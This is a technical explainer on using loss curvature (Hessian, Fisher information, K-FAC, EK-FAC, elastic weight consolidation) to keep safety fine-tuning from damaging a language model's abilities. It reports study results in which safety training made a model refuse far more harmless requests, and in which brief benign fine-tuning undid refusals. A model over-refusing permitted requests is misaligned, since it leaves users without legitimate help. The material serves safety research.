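# Using loss curvature to decide which parameters safety fine-tuning may change

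## What loss curvature says about the side effects of safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, using a smaller set of examples. Safety fine-tuning aims to make the model safer, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. The same weights serve many behaviours, so adjusting them for one purpose can have side effects, which are changes in behaviour that the developers did not intend. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights change. Developers can use it to estimate side effects in advance, and several methods use it to decide which changes fine-tuning may make.

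### Two protection problems

Safety training can reduce a model's general ability, which researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on Llama3-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained the model on pairs of safer and less safe answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, fell from 34% to 15% on one benchmark. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems also fell, from 75.4% to 62.6%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 57.8%. The same method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics accuracy by only about one point, but it also barely reduced attack success on that benchmark, from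 41.9% to 40.9%.

Besides reducing accuracy, safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model that refused about 5% of harmless requests before training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 curated safety examples, and 35% afterward.

The safety tax is common but not inevitable, and its size depends on the model and the method. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training on one widely used safety dataset cut the average reasoning score of the small Qwen3-0.6B from 51.7 to 39.1. Their own method trains a model on answers it generates itself, guided by a copy of the model with safety instructions in its prompt. On Qwen3-8B, this method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27% to 2% and slightly raised the reasoning score.

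Later training can also weaken safety that a model already has, including within a developer's own pipeline. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released training stages of the open model OLMo 3 Instruct. On a safety benchmark, 4.8% of its answers were unsafe after supervised fine-tuning, and 9.8% were unsafe after the preference and reinforcement learning stages that followed.

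Both problems appear in one experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, which reduced attack success to zero but also lowered MMLU from 68.6% to 63.1%. They then trained the resulting model on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. This took only 25 updates at their settings, yet attack success rose to 59.6% with full fine-tuning and 11.0% with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights. Guo and colleagues stress that refusals are much more fragile than knowledge, but full fine-tuning also lowered MMLU to 47.2%, so those 25 updates damaged the model more broadly.

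In principle, the same method can preserve general abilities during safety training or refusals during later training. A developer measures the curvature of the loss on examples of the behaviour to keep, then uses it to limit how training changes the parameters. But success with refusals is only limited evidence that the method would work for general abilities. Refusing is a fairly uniform behaviour, whereas general ability covers arithmetic, coding, factual recall and much else, so a method that preserves refusals may still fail to preserve all of these.

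### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A loss is a number that is low when a model does well on a set of examples. For language models it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9.

Methods measure curvature on reference data, which are examples that represent the behaviour to be protected. The loss on these examples, called the reference loss, is a substitute for the scores developers care about, such as accuracy. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a drop in an evaluation score but then uses a reference loss instead, because scores often take a lot of compute to calculate or have no usable derivatives.

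The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j changes. A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. Most of these approximations are based on the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights change.

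### The second-order estimate

Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ + d, where d lists the change in every weight. Along the straight line between the two points, the reference loss L starts with slope gᵀd and curvature dᵀHd. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

At a minimum of the reference loss the gradient is zero and the middle term drops out. What remains is the second-order estimate:

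change in reference loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd.

The factor of one half comes from averaging the slope, which grows linearly from zero at the start of the move to dᵀHd at the end.

A simple example is a model with two weights that do not interact, where the reference loss has curvature 100 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, which is ten thousand times less. The second weight would have to move by 10 to raise the loss by 0.5. If safety training can reach its goal by changing only the second weight, it can do so with almost no increase in the reference loss.

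Researchers first applied the formula to neural networks for pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. Around 1990, *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) used it to pick the weights whose removal would raise the training error least. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork) then introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which accounts for the interactions between weights that the earlier method ignored.

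### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that the gradient of the reference loss is near zero, the step is small, and the reference data represent what matters.

A gradient near zero was a reasonable assumption for pruning, where one trains a network to convergence and then prunes it on the same data. The assumption is less reliable for a language model, because the reference data are often not what the model trained on last. Even a modest slope can outweigh the effect of curvature. If the loss in the example had a slope of 0.1 along the second weight, moving that weight by 0.1 would change the loss by 0.01 through the slope alone, which is 200 times the change from curvature. The slope would raise or lower the loss depending on which way the weight moved.

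One remedy deals with the slope directly. Sun and colleagues split the safety tax of each training step into a first-order term, which depends on whether the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, and a second-order remainder. To protect general ability, their method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. On a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, the score on a mathematics benchmark held (92.8% before, 93.1% after), but a coding score dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. Their guarantee doesn't rule out this drop, because it covers only the reasoning objective whose gradient they use, and it only bounds the remaining tax, by the squared step sizes times a constant that caps the curvature.

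Another remedy is to choose a reference loss that the original model minimises by construction. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that the original model matches the reference distribution exactly, which they call idealised. The increase in loss then equals the divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the new model's. One can also use that divergence as the reference loss, whether or not the original model was optimal. It starts at zero and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero. However, every change in the outputs then counts as damage, including improvements.

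How small a step has to be is an empirical question. Le Cun and colleagues compared predicted and actual error as they deleted weights from a digit-recognition network that had 2,578. The two agreed for about the first 800 deletions and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to interactions between weights, which they had left out, and to terms beyond the quadratic. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, gives a stricter condition, that the Hessian must stay constant along the whole path of the change. Fine-tuning makes many small updates, and their sum has to be small because the curvature can change along the way.

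The theory of loss curvature doesn't help with choosing the reference data. A Hessian measured on mathematics problems contains no information about how readily a model refuses harmless requests, except where solving the problems and refusing requests depend on the same weights. A method could therefore keep the loss on mathematics problems unchanged and still allow the jump in false refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded.

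Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that even a close substitute for the original training data can be inadequate. They trained a model on one instruction dataset, then fine-tuned it on other tasks while penalising any rise in loss on a substitute for the first dataset. Two of the substitutes had identical questions. The one with answers from GPT-4, which had also written the answers in the original dataset, preserved the original behaviour better at every penalty strength. Chen and colleagues present this as protecting safety during later training, but the original dataset contained general instructions rather than refusals, so they measured something closer to the retention of general ability. They also constrained the loss itself, not its curvature. Their finding about substitutes should still apply to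 curvature, because a Hessian depends on the data used to compute it.

### Why the unit is a direction

In the example above, how much changing one weight raised the loss didn't depend on changes to the others, but in real networks it usually does. Suppose two weights multiply nearly the same input and the network adds the results. The output then depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, so raising both changes the output a lot, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes it.

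Give the combined change "both up together" a curvature of 100 and the change "one up, one down" a curvature of 0.01. The Hessian now has 50.005 in both diagonal entries and 49.995 in both off-diagonal ones. Looked at singly, the weights are equally important, and a method that scores each weight separately gets the joint moves badly wrong:

| Move | Actual cost (½ dᵀHd) | Cost from adding up single weights |
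|---|---|---|
| First weight +0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both weights +0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| First +0.1, second −0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

A direction is a combined change to the weights in fixed proportions. It is sharp if the reference loss rises quickly along it and flat if the loss hardly rises. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that do not interact, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. To estimate the rise in loss from any move, multiply each eigenvalue by the squared distance moved along its eigenvector, add the results, and halve the total. Hassibi and Stork reported, to their surprise, that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had studied, which is why scoring weights one at a time led to the wrong deletions.

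In large models, a few directions seem to account for much of the curvature. Guo and colleagues estimated it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 100 refusals and from 100 science questions, and looked at the 64 sharpest directions in each part of the network. The sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Some of this concentration comes from the method, since a matrix built from 100 examples can have curvature in at most 100 directions. Refusals also resemble one another in wording, which would raise the refusal figure. The gap between the two kinds of data is therefore more informative than either percentage.

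Fine-tuning has side effects that are not negligible, so its updates cannot be behaving like random steps on a fixed quadratic surface, which would mostly miss the few sharp directions. Springer and colleagues work out the random case as a baseline. A step in a random direction raises the loss, on average, by half the step's squared length times the mean curvature over all directions. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, with a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and zero in the rest. A random step of length 1 then raises the loss by less than a millionth on average, while a step of the same length along a sharp direction raises it by 50.

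### Penalising, forbidding and tracing

Methods use curvature in three ways. One is to penalise changes by adding the estimated increase in loss to the training objective. Training can then still move weights in sharp directions, but only where the safety gain outweighs the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation does this one weight at a time. In the first two-weight example, suppose that the safety objective has a constant slope of 0.001 for both weights. With a penalty equal to the estimated increase in loss, the first weight settles after moving 0.00001 and the second after moving 0.1.

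Projection forbids a change by removing the part of each update that lies in the protected directions. The first weight would then not move at all, while training could move the second freely. This protects more firmly, but it requires a cut-off between sharp and flat directions, and safety training loses any improvement that depended on movement in the protected ones. The protected directions can also be chosen without using loss curvature. To protect general ability during safety training, Niu and colleagues derive them from the inputs that each layer receives when the model processes general-task text.

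Tracing is the search for the training examples behind a side effect. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were added to or removed from its training data. It multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse Hessian of the model's training loss, not of a separate reference loss. The estimated shift in the weights is therefore small in sharp directions, where changing the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other training data, and large in flat ones. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a measured behaviour gives the example's estimated effect on that behaviour. A developer whose model has begun to refuse harmless questions could rank the safety examples by their estimated effect on those refusals and remove or rewrite the worst.

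## How curvature is computed for a large model

The full Hessian of a large language model has too many entries to store, so developers approximate it. They drop part of its formula, estimate the rest from a sample of gradients, and leave out the interactions between most pairs of weights. Each step saves memory or time but adds error.

### Splitting the Hessian

A language model turns its input into logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss compares those scores with the correct token. The loss can curve for two reasons: it bends as the logits change, and the logits themselves bend as the weights change. Differentiating twice with the chain rule separates the two effects:

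H = G + R

G = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀBₙJₙ

R = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ rₙₖ ∇²zₙₖ

Here N is the number of predictions in the reference data. For prediction n, Jₙ holds the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights, and Bₙ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The number rₙₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to logit k, and ∇²zₙₖ is the Hessian of that logit with respect to the weights. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if the logits are linear in the weights, and R is the residual.

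Developers keep G and drop R because R can make the curvature negative in some directions. In a quadratic estimate with negative curvature, the predicted loss falls without limit as the step gets longer. G alone avoids this problem because the loss is convex in the logits, so G is never negative in any direction.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists the cases in which dropping R introduces little error. One is a model whose predictions are nearly perfect on every example, so that each rₙₖ is close to zero. This is rare with ordinary text, because the next word is often uncertain. R can still be small if the correct tokens appear about as often as the model predicts, since the positive and negative slopes then tend to cancel. The slopes do not cancel in this way when the reference data contain unlikely tokens more often than the model predicts.

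Another case is a very wide network, whose outputs stay close to linear in the weights throughout training. A third is a network with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) states that H and G coincide for such networks, but Hong and colleagues point out that they coincide only within a layer. In the network u = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), the output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed, but the mixed second derivative equals x whenever the unit is active. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so even the within-layer result does not apply to them.

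There is a better reason to use G for protecting behaviour than that R is small. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing facts in a model without harming its general abilities, measures damage by a Bregman divergence, which is the change in the loss minus the part that is linear in the logits. For a language model's usual loss, this equals the divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the new model's, the alternative reference loss described earlier. The Hessian of the Bregman divergence at the starting weights is exactly G, so a method that uses G protects the model's present outputs.

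### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information

To compute the Fisher information, we draw a label for each input from the model's own output probabilities and take the gradient of that label's log-probability. The Fisher information is the average of this gradient times its own transpose, over inputs and draws.

For a language model the two matrices are identical, and the proof takes a few lines. Let z be the logits and p the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them. The loss for correct token y is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its slope with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives

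B = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The label y has disappeared. Now average (p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ over labels drawn from p. Since e_y averages to p and e_y e_yᵀ averages to diag(p), the result is again diag(p) − ppᵀ. Putting J on both sides turns one expression into G and the other into the Fisher information.

For example, suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary gives the first token a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to that token's logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A label drawn from the model's probabilities is the first token 90% of the time, with squared slope 0.1² = 0.01, and the second token 10% of the time, with squared slope 0.9² = 0.81. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature.

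This equality is useful because it replaces second derivatives with ordinary gradients, which training software already computes. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the loss on a sequence must be the sum over its tokens. This condition is easy to break in code because software often reports the mean. Taking the mean divides the curvature by the number of tokens, but it divides the squared gradient by the square of that number, so the estimate for a sequence of 512 tokens would be 512 times too small. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn about scaling bugs of this kind in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a tutorial with test cases, and admit that some of them have struggled to test their own code fully.

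### True, empirical and batched Fisher

Programs that claim to compute the Fisher information often compute something else. Write gₙ for the gradient on example n with the label in the data, ĝₙ for the gradient with a label drawn from the model, and ḡ_b for the average of gₙ over a batch b. The common versions are:

- True Fisher: F = (1/N) Σₙ E[ĝₙĝₙᵀ], where E averages over the model's own labels.
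- Empirical Fisher: F_emp = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ.
- Batched shortcut: F_batch = (1/M) Σ_b ḡ_bḡ_bᵀ, for M batches.

Computing the true Fisher exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible label. This is feasible for a classifier with ten classes but not for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so language-model work samples one label at each position instead. The sampled labels replace the original ones, while the input text stays the same.

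The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data instead of drawing them from the model's predictions. It matches the true Fisher on average if the labels in the data occur as often as the model predicts. In the two-token example, it is 0.01 if the data always contain the likely token and 0.81 if they always contain the unlikely one, while the true Fisher is 0.09. In a more extreme example from *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, a one-weight model with loss ½θ² has curvature 1 everywhere, but its empirical Fisher is θ², which falls to zero at the minimum. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that the empirical Fisher need not capture any useful curvature, and that the conditions for it to approach the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice.

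The difference between true and empirical curvature matters for refusals, which a safety-trained model may produce very confidently. If the model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.99 in the two-token setting, the true curvature is 0.0099 and the empirical value is 0.0001, about a hundred times less. Sampling labels from the model removes this bias but adds noise. In this example, 99% of the true value comes from the 1% of draws that pick the other token, so a small sample of confident refusals could miss most of the curvature.

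Some researchers deliberately choose the empirical Fisher. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses it for influence estimates, on the grounds that the curvature should come from the loss on which the model trained. That is a good reason to use the training loss, but not to prefer observed labels over labels sampled from the model. Influence functions are derived using the Hessian of the training loss, which the true Fisher usually approximates more closely than the empirical Fisher does.

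Training software normally returns one average gradient per batch, so the batched shortcut squares that average instead of averaging the squares of the individual gradients. Suppose a weight has gradients of +1 and −1 on two examples. The mean of the squares is 1, but the square of the mean is 0. If the signs were random and independent, the squared mean would average ½. For b examples with independent gradients that average to zero, the shortcut's result is on average b times too small. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) explains that multiplying by the batch size gives an unbiased estimate if the labels come from the model. With labels from the data, some bias remains because those gradients need not average to zero.

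van de Ven (2025) writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the shortcut is probably the most common version in research on learning tasks in sequence. He compared the options on small image classifiers, where the aim was to preserve earlier image tasks, not a language model's abilities or safety. On one benchmark, training took 972 seconds with the exact Fisher, 817 with drawn labels, 667 with batches and 627 with no penalty. After he tuned the penalty's strength, the versions with a penalty reached final accuracies within two points of each other. On an easier benchmark, the best strength was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. A penalty strength copied from another paper may therefore be badly wrong if that paper computed the Fisher differently.

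### What a diagonal loses

The Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The simplest way to shrink it is to keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. This treats the weights as independent.

In the earlier example of two weights that feed the same sum, the diagonal gives an estimated loss increase of 0.5 both for raising the weights together and for raising one while lowering the other. The loss actually rises by 1.00 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

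The diagonal estimate is the average of the two true loss increases. In general, when the signs of a step are random, the diagonal gives the correct loss increase on average. But training steps are not random, and the possible error grows with the number of weights. If a thousand weights all feed the same sum, moving them together can raise the loss by a thousand times the diagonal estimate.

Methods that use inverse curvature, such as influence functions, err in the opposite direction under the diagonal approximation. In the same example, the true inverse is 100 along the flat direction and 0.01 along the sharp one. The diagonal approximation gives 0.02 for both, so it understates how far the weights would move along the flat direction by a factor of about 5,000.

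### K-FAC

A less drastic reduction keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. The matrix then consists of separate blocks along its diagonal, which can be computed and inverted one at a time. The error in the two-weight example now occurs between layers. If changes in two layers move the outputs in the same way, making both changes raises the loss by more than the sum of the blocks' estimates. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the interactions between blocks become relatively small as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have large vocabularies, but the result covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initial weights. Fine-tuning changes many layers of a trained network towards one goal, so the missing terms may well add up.

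A single layer's block is still far too large to store. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, a size found in Llama-3-8B, has about 59 million weights, so its block has 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries and would take up about 14 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, exploits the form of a layer's gradient. The layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to produce outputs s = Wa. Let g be the slope of a drawn label's log-probability with respect to s. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is then simply gᵢaⱼ. The exact curvature entry for that weight and the one connecting input l to output k is the average of four factors, and K-FAC splits this average in two:

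E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] × E[aⱼaₗ].

A program therefore needs only two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ], which records how the inputs vary together, and S = E[ggᵀ], which records the same for the output gradients. The approximate block is A ⊗ S, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of A by a full copy of S. The program doesn't have to build this large matrix, because its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹ and its eigenvalues are the products of the eigenvalues of A and S. The same structure lets Ikram and colleagues filter updates without building the matrix.

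The split is valid if the activations are independent of the output gradients, but often they are not. Suppose an input is 1 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, and the output gradient is also 1 on those tokens and zero elsewhere. The true curvature for the connecting weight is 0.01. K-FAC multiplies the input's mean square, 0.01, by the gradient's mean square, also 0.01, and gets 0.0001. K-FAC can therefore understate the curvature of a mechanism that is rarely active but matters greatly when it is, as might be the case for refusal on general reference text.

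### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each of them afresh. A program finds the eigenvectors of A and S, expresses each drawn-label gradient in the directions they define, and stores the average squared size along every direction:

Λₖ = E[(Uᵀĝ)ₖ²],

where the columns of U are the K-FAC eigenvectors. In the example of the rarely active input, this measurement returns the correct 0.01, provided that the weight lies along one of those eigenvectors. In experiments on small classifiers of handwritten digits, Hong and colleagues attributed most of the error to the eigenvalues that EK-FAC corrects. EK-FAC cannot correct the directions themselves, so any interaction between them stays out of the estimate.

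The correction also helps with sequences, where a layer applies the same weights to every token and its gradient is therefore a sum over positions. Curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, T, if the positions' contributions were independent, and in proportion to T² if they were identical. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* computes A and S as if positions were independent, then uses the full summed gradients to measure Λ. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) distinguishes two ways of applying K-FAC itself. The "expand" version treats each position as a separate example, while "reduce" combines the positions first and generally needs less computation and memory.

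For the 4,096 by 14,336 layer, the storage works out as follows:

| Approximation | Numbers stored | What it leaves out, apart from other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | Nothing |
| Diagonal | 59 million | All interactions between weights |
| K-FAC | 222 million | Dependence between activations and output gradients |
| EK-FAC | 281 million | Interactions between K-FAC's directions |

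EK-FAC stores about 4.8 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Llama-3-8B has 96 matrices of this size, for which K-FAC would store 21 billion numbers, or about 85 gigabytes at four bytes each. The factorization reduces computation even more than storage. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its width, or about 2 × 10²³ for the full block and 3 × 10¹² for A and S together.

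### Damping

Inverse curvature is unstable in flat directions. A direction with curvature 100 has inverse 0.01, but one with curvature 0.0001 has inverse 10,000, and a small error in the second curvature greatly changes its inverse. Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which means inverting G + λI instead of G, where G is the curvature matrix and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, the inverse barely changes in the sharp direction but falls from 10,000 to about 10 in the flat one.

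Damping acts as a penalty on how far the weights move in any direction. This is sensible because the quadratic estimate holds only near the starting point, and an undamped inverse can produce a step far outside that region. But λ largely determines the result in flat directions, and published values differ widely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets it to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses 10⁻¹² for EK-FAC, which is almost no damping, and describes its factors as well determined because they come from about 130,000 token positions. More data makes the estimates of small eigenvalues more precise but does not extend the region in which the quadratic estimate holds.

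A penalty or a projection does not require an inverse, so it can work without damping. Adding λ to a penalty would still help by discouraging large moves in directions whose curvature the approximation had missed.

### Avoiding the large matrix altogether

Without storing any curvature information, a developer can estimate how much a finished update, d, raises the loss. The product Gd takes about as much computation as a gradient, and it gives the estimate ½dᵀGd without any of K-FAC's assumptions. This estimate can be used to check a stored approximation, but it doesn't show which other updates would have been safer.

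Repeating the same products can approximate an inverse, but this often takes thousands of rounds. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such iterative methods gave no usable influence estimates within a practical time, and used EK-FAC instead.

Random projection shrinks each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. This approximately preserves inner products between gradients. For gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. With k = 4,096, the curvature matrix for the whole model has only 17 million entries and includes interactions between layers. However, the compressed numbers no longer correspond to particular weights, so the method is better suited to influence estimates, which compare gradients with one another, than to penalties or filters, which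 must act on the weights. Despite the similar name, random projection does not restrict training.

The cheapest estimate of all reuses a by-product of training. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared batch gradient in order to set step sizes:

vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)ḡₜ²,

where ḡₜ is the average gradient of the batch at step t. This is the diagonal of the batched shortcut, averaged over recent steps. Li and colleagues tried it in place of the usual diagonal estimate in six settings and found similar performance overall. Computing the usual estimate had taken between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the setting, while loading the stored record took less than a second. For elastic weight consolidation they had to rescale it. On one image benchmark, where the aim was to preserve earlier image tasks, accuracy was 75.3% with rescaling and 61.5%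 without, against 76.0% for the usual estimate.

A more basic drawback for safety fine-tuning is that nobody chose the data behind the record for this purpose. With the default β of 0.999, the record mostly reflects the last thousand or so training steps (Li and colleagues say 10,000, but the formula gives about 1,000), and the data in those steps may have little to do with the behaviour a developer wants to keep. Developers also seldom release these records with a model's weights, so the method is mainly available to whoever trained the model.

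### Data and compute in published runs

Fitting EK-FAC takes one pass over the data to collect A and S, a calculation of their eigenvectors, and a second pass to measure Λ. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) timed all three stages on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights and found that the total time grew almost in proportion to model size. It stored the factors at 32-bit precision and ran the model at 16-bit. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion weights, but for its largest models it had to divide each layer's factors into smaller blocks to save memory. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used 820 GPU-hours for a sweep of 125 jobs, each of which computed EK-FAC influence scores and two simpler kinds.

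Studies differ more in how much data they use to compute curvature than in their method. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used about 20 million tokens to compute K-FAC factors for a 7-billion-weight model. Ikram and colleagues used 10,000 Wikipedia samples by default and also tested far fewer. They used curvature to protect general ability while making 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 73.5% before editing. After editing, it was 75% with curvature from 100 samples, 57.5% with 10 samples, and 50% with no protection.

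K-FAC needs so little data because it assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. Used directly, 100 gradients can show curvature in at most 100 directions. K-FAC instead combines every input pattern in the sample with every output gradient, including pairs that never occurred together, and every token adds to both collections. It therefore estimates curvature in directions that were never measured directly, and a small sample doesn't show where the independence assumption makes those estimates wrong.

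The choice of tokens can matter as much as their number. When Ikram and colleagues applied edits in successive groups, they also measured curvature on earlier edits so that later edits would not undo them. Leaving the prompts out of that measurement cut the share of successful edits from 71% to 12%, even though they used larger groups and more tokens. They are unsure why, but suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent.

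Memory remains the tighter limit because the factors grow with the square of a layer's width. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses curvature to keep separately fine-tuned skills from interfering when they are merged. It tests compressing the factors through 8-bit storage, pruning, smaller blocks and low-rank approximation, and shows that they can move between GPU and ordinary memory during training and remain useful.

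Many projects save memory by measuring curvature in fewer layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covers only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately, and leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens. It acknowledges that this probably misses some influence. Such omissions make the results incomplete when tracing influence, but they are a bigger problem when protecting parameters, because fine-tuning could change the unmeasured weights without limit. Ikram and colleagues avoid this by training only the five matrices whose curvature they measured, which leaves fewer weights available for the edits.

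## Penalising changes to important parameters with elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss for moving each weight away from its old value, and the penalty is larger for weights with more Fisher information. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC so that a network could learn a second task without forgetting the first or needing to keep the first task's data. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to the old task.

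### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

In the Bayesian view, training data make some settings of the weights more probable than others. After the old data D_A, those probabilities form a posterior, p(θ | D_A). When the new data D_B arrive, the old posterior serves as the new prior, and Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data, summed over examples. The second term contains everything the old data imply about the weights, so if we knew it exactly, we would no longer need the old data.

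Nobody can compute or store this posterior for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, using what statisticians call Laplace's method. If training on the old data has reached a minimum, θ_A, the slope there is zero and a second-order expansion gives

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A) + constant.

This is the same second-order estimate of the loss increase, interpreted as a negative log-probability. Because it is quadratic, the distribution is Gaussian, with its mean at the old weights and H_A as its inverse covariance. The old data determine the weights precisely in sharp directions.

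Two simplifications follow. EWC replaces H_A with the number of old examples, N_A, times their average Fisher information, and then keeps only the diagonal. Each weight now has its own Gaussian with variance 1/(N_A Fᵢ). With 10,000 old examples, a weight with Fisher information of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a weight with 0.0001 has a standard deviation of 1. Replacing N_A with an adjustable number λ and reversing the signs gives the EWC loss:

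L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on the new data, Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the old data, and θ_A,ᵢ is that weight's old value. The Fisher values stay fixed during training, so each step needs little extra computation. However, the method has to store a Fisher value and an old value for every weight, which takes 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at four bytes per number.

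When the aim is to protect general abilities during safety training, the old data are general text and the new data are the safety examples.

### Choosing the strength

The effect of λ is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the new loss has curvature h and its minimum is at θ_B. Setting the slope of the EWC loss to zero shows that the weight moves a fraction h/(h + λF) of the way from its old value to θ_B. With h = 1, the fractions are:

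| λ | Important weight (F = 100) | Unimportant weight (F = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

EWC is useful only when λ is large enough to protect the important weights but small enough to let the others change. This range is wide only if the Fisher values differ a lot and the model can learn the new task by changing the weights with low Fisher values.

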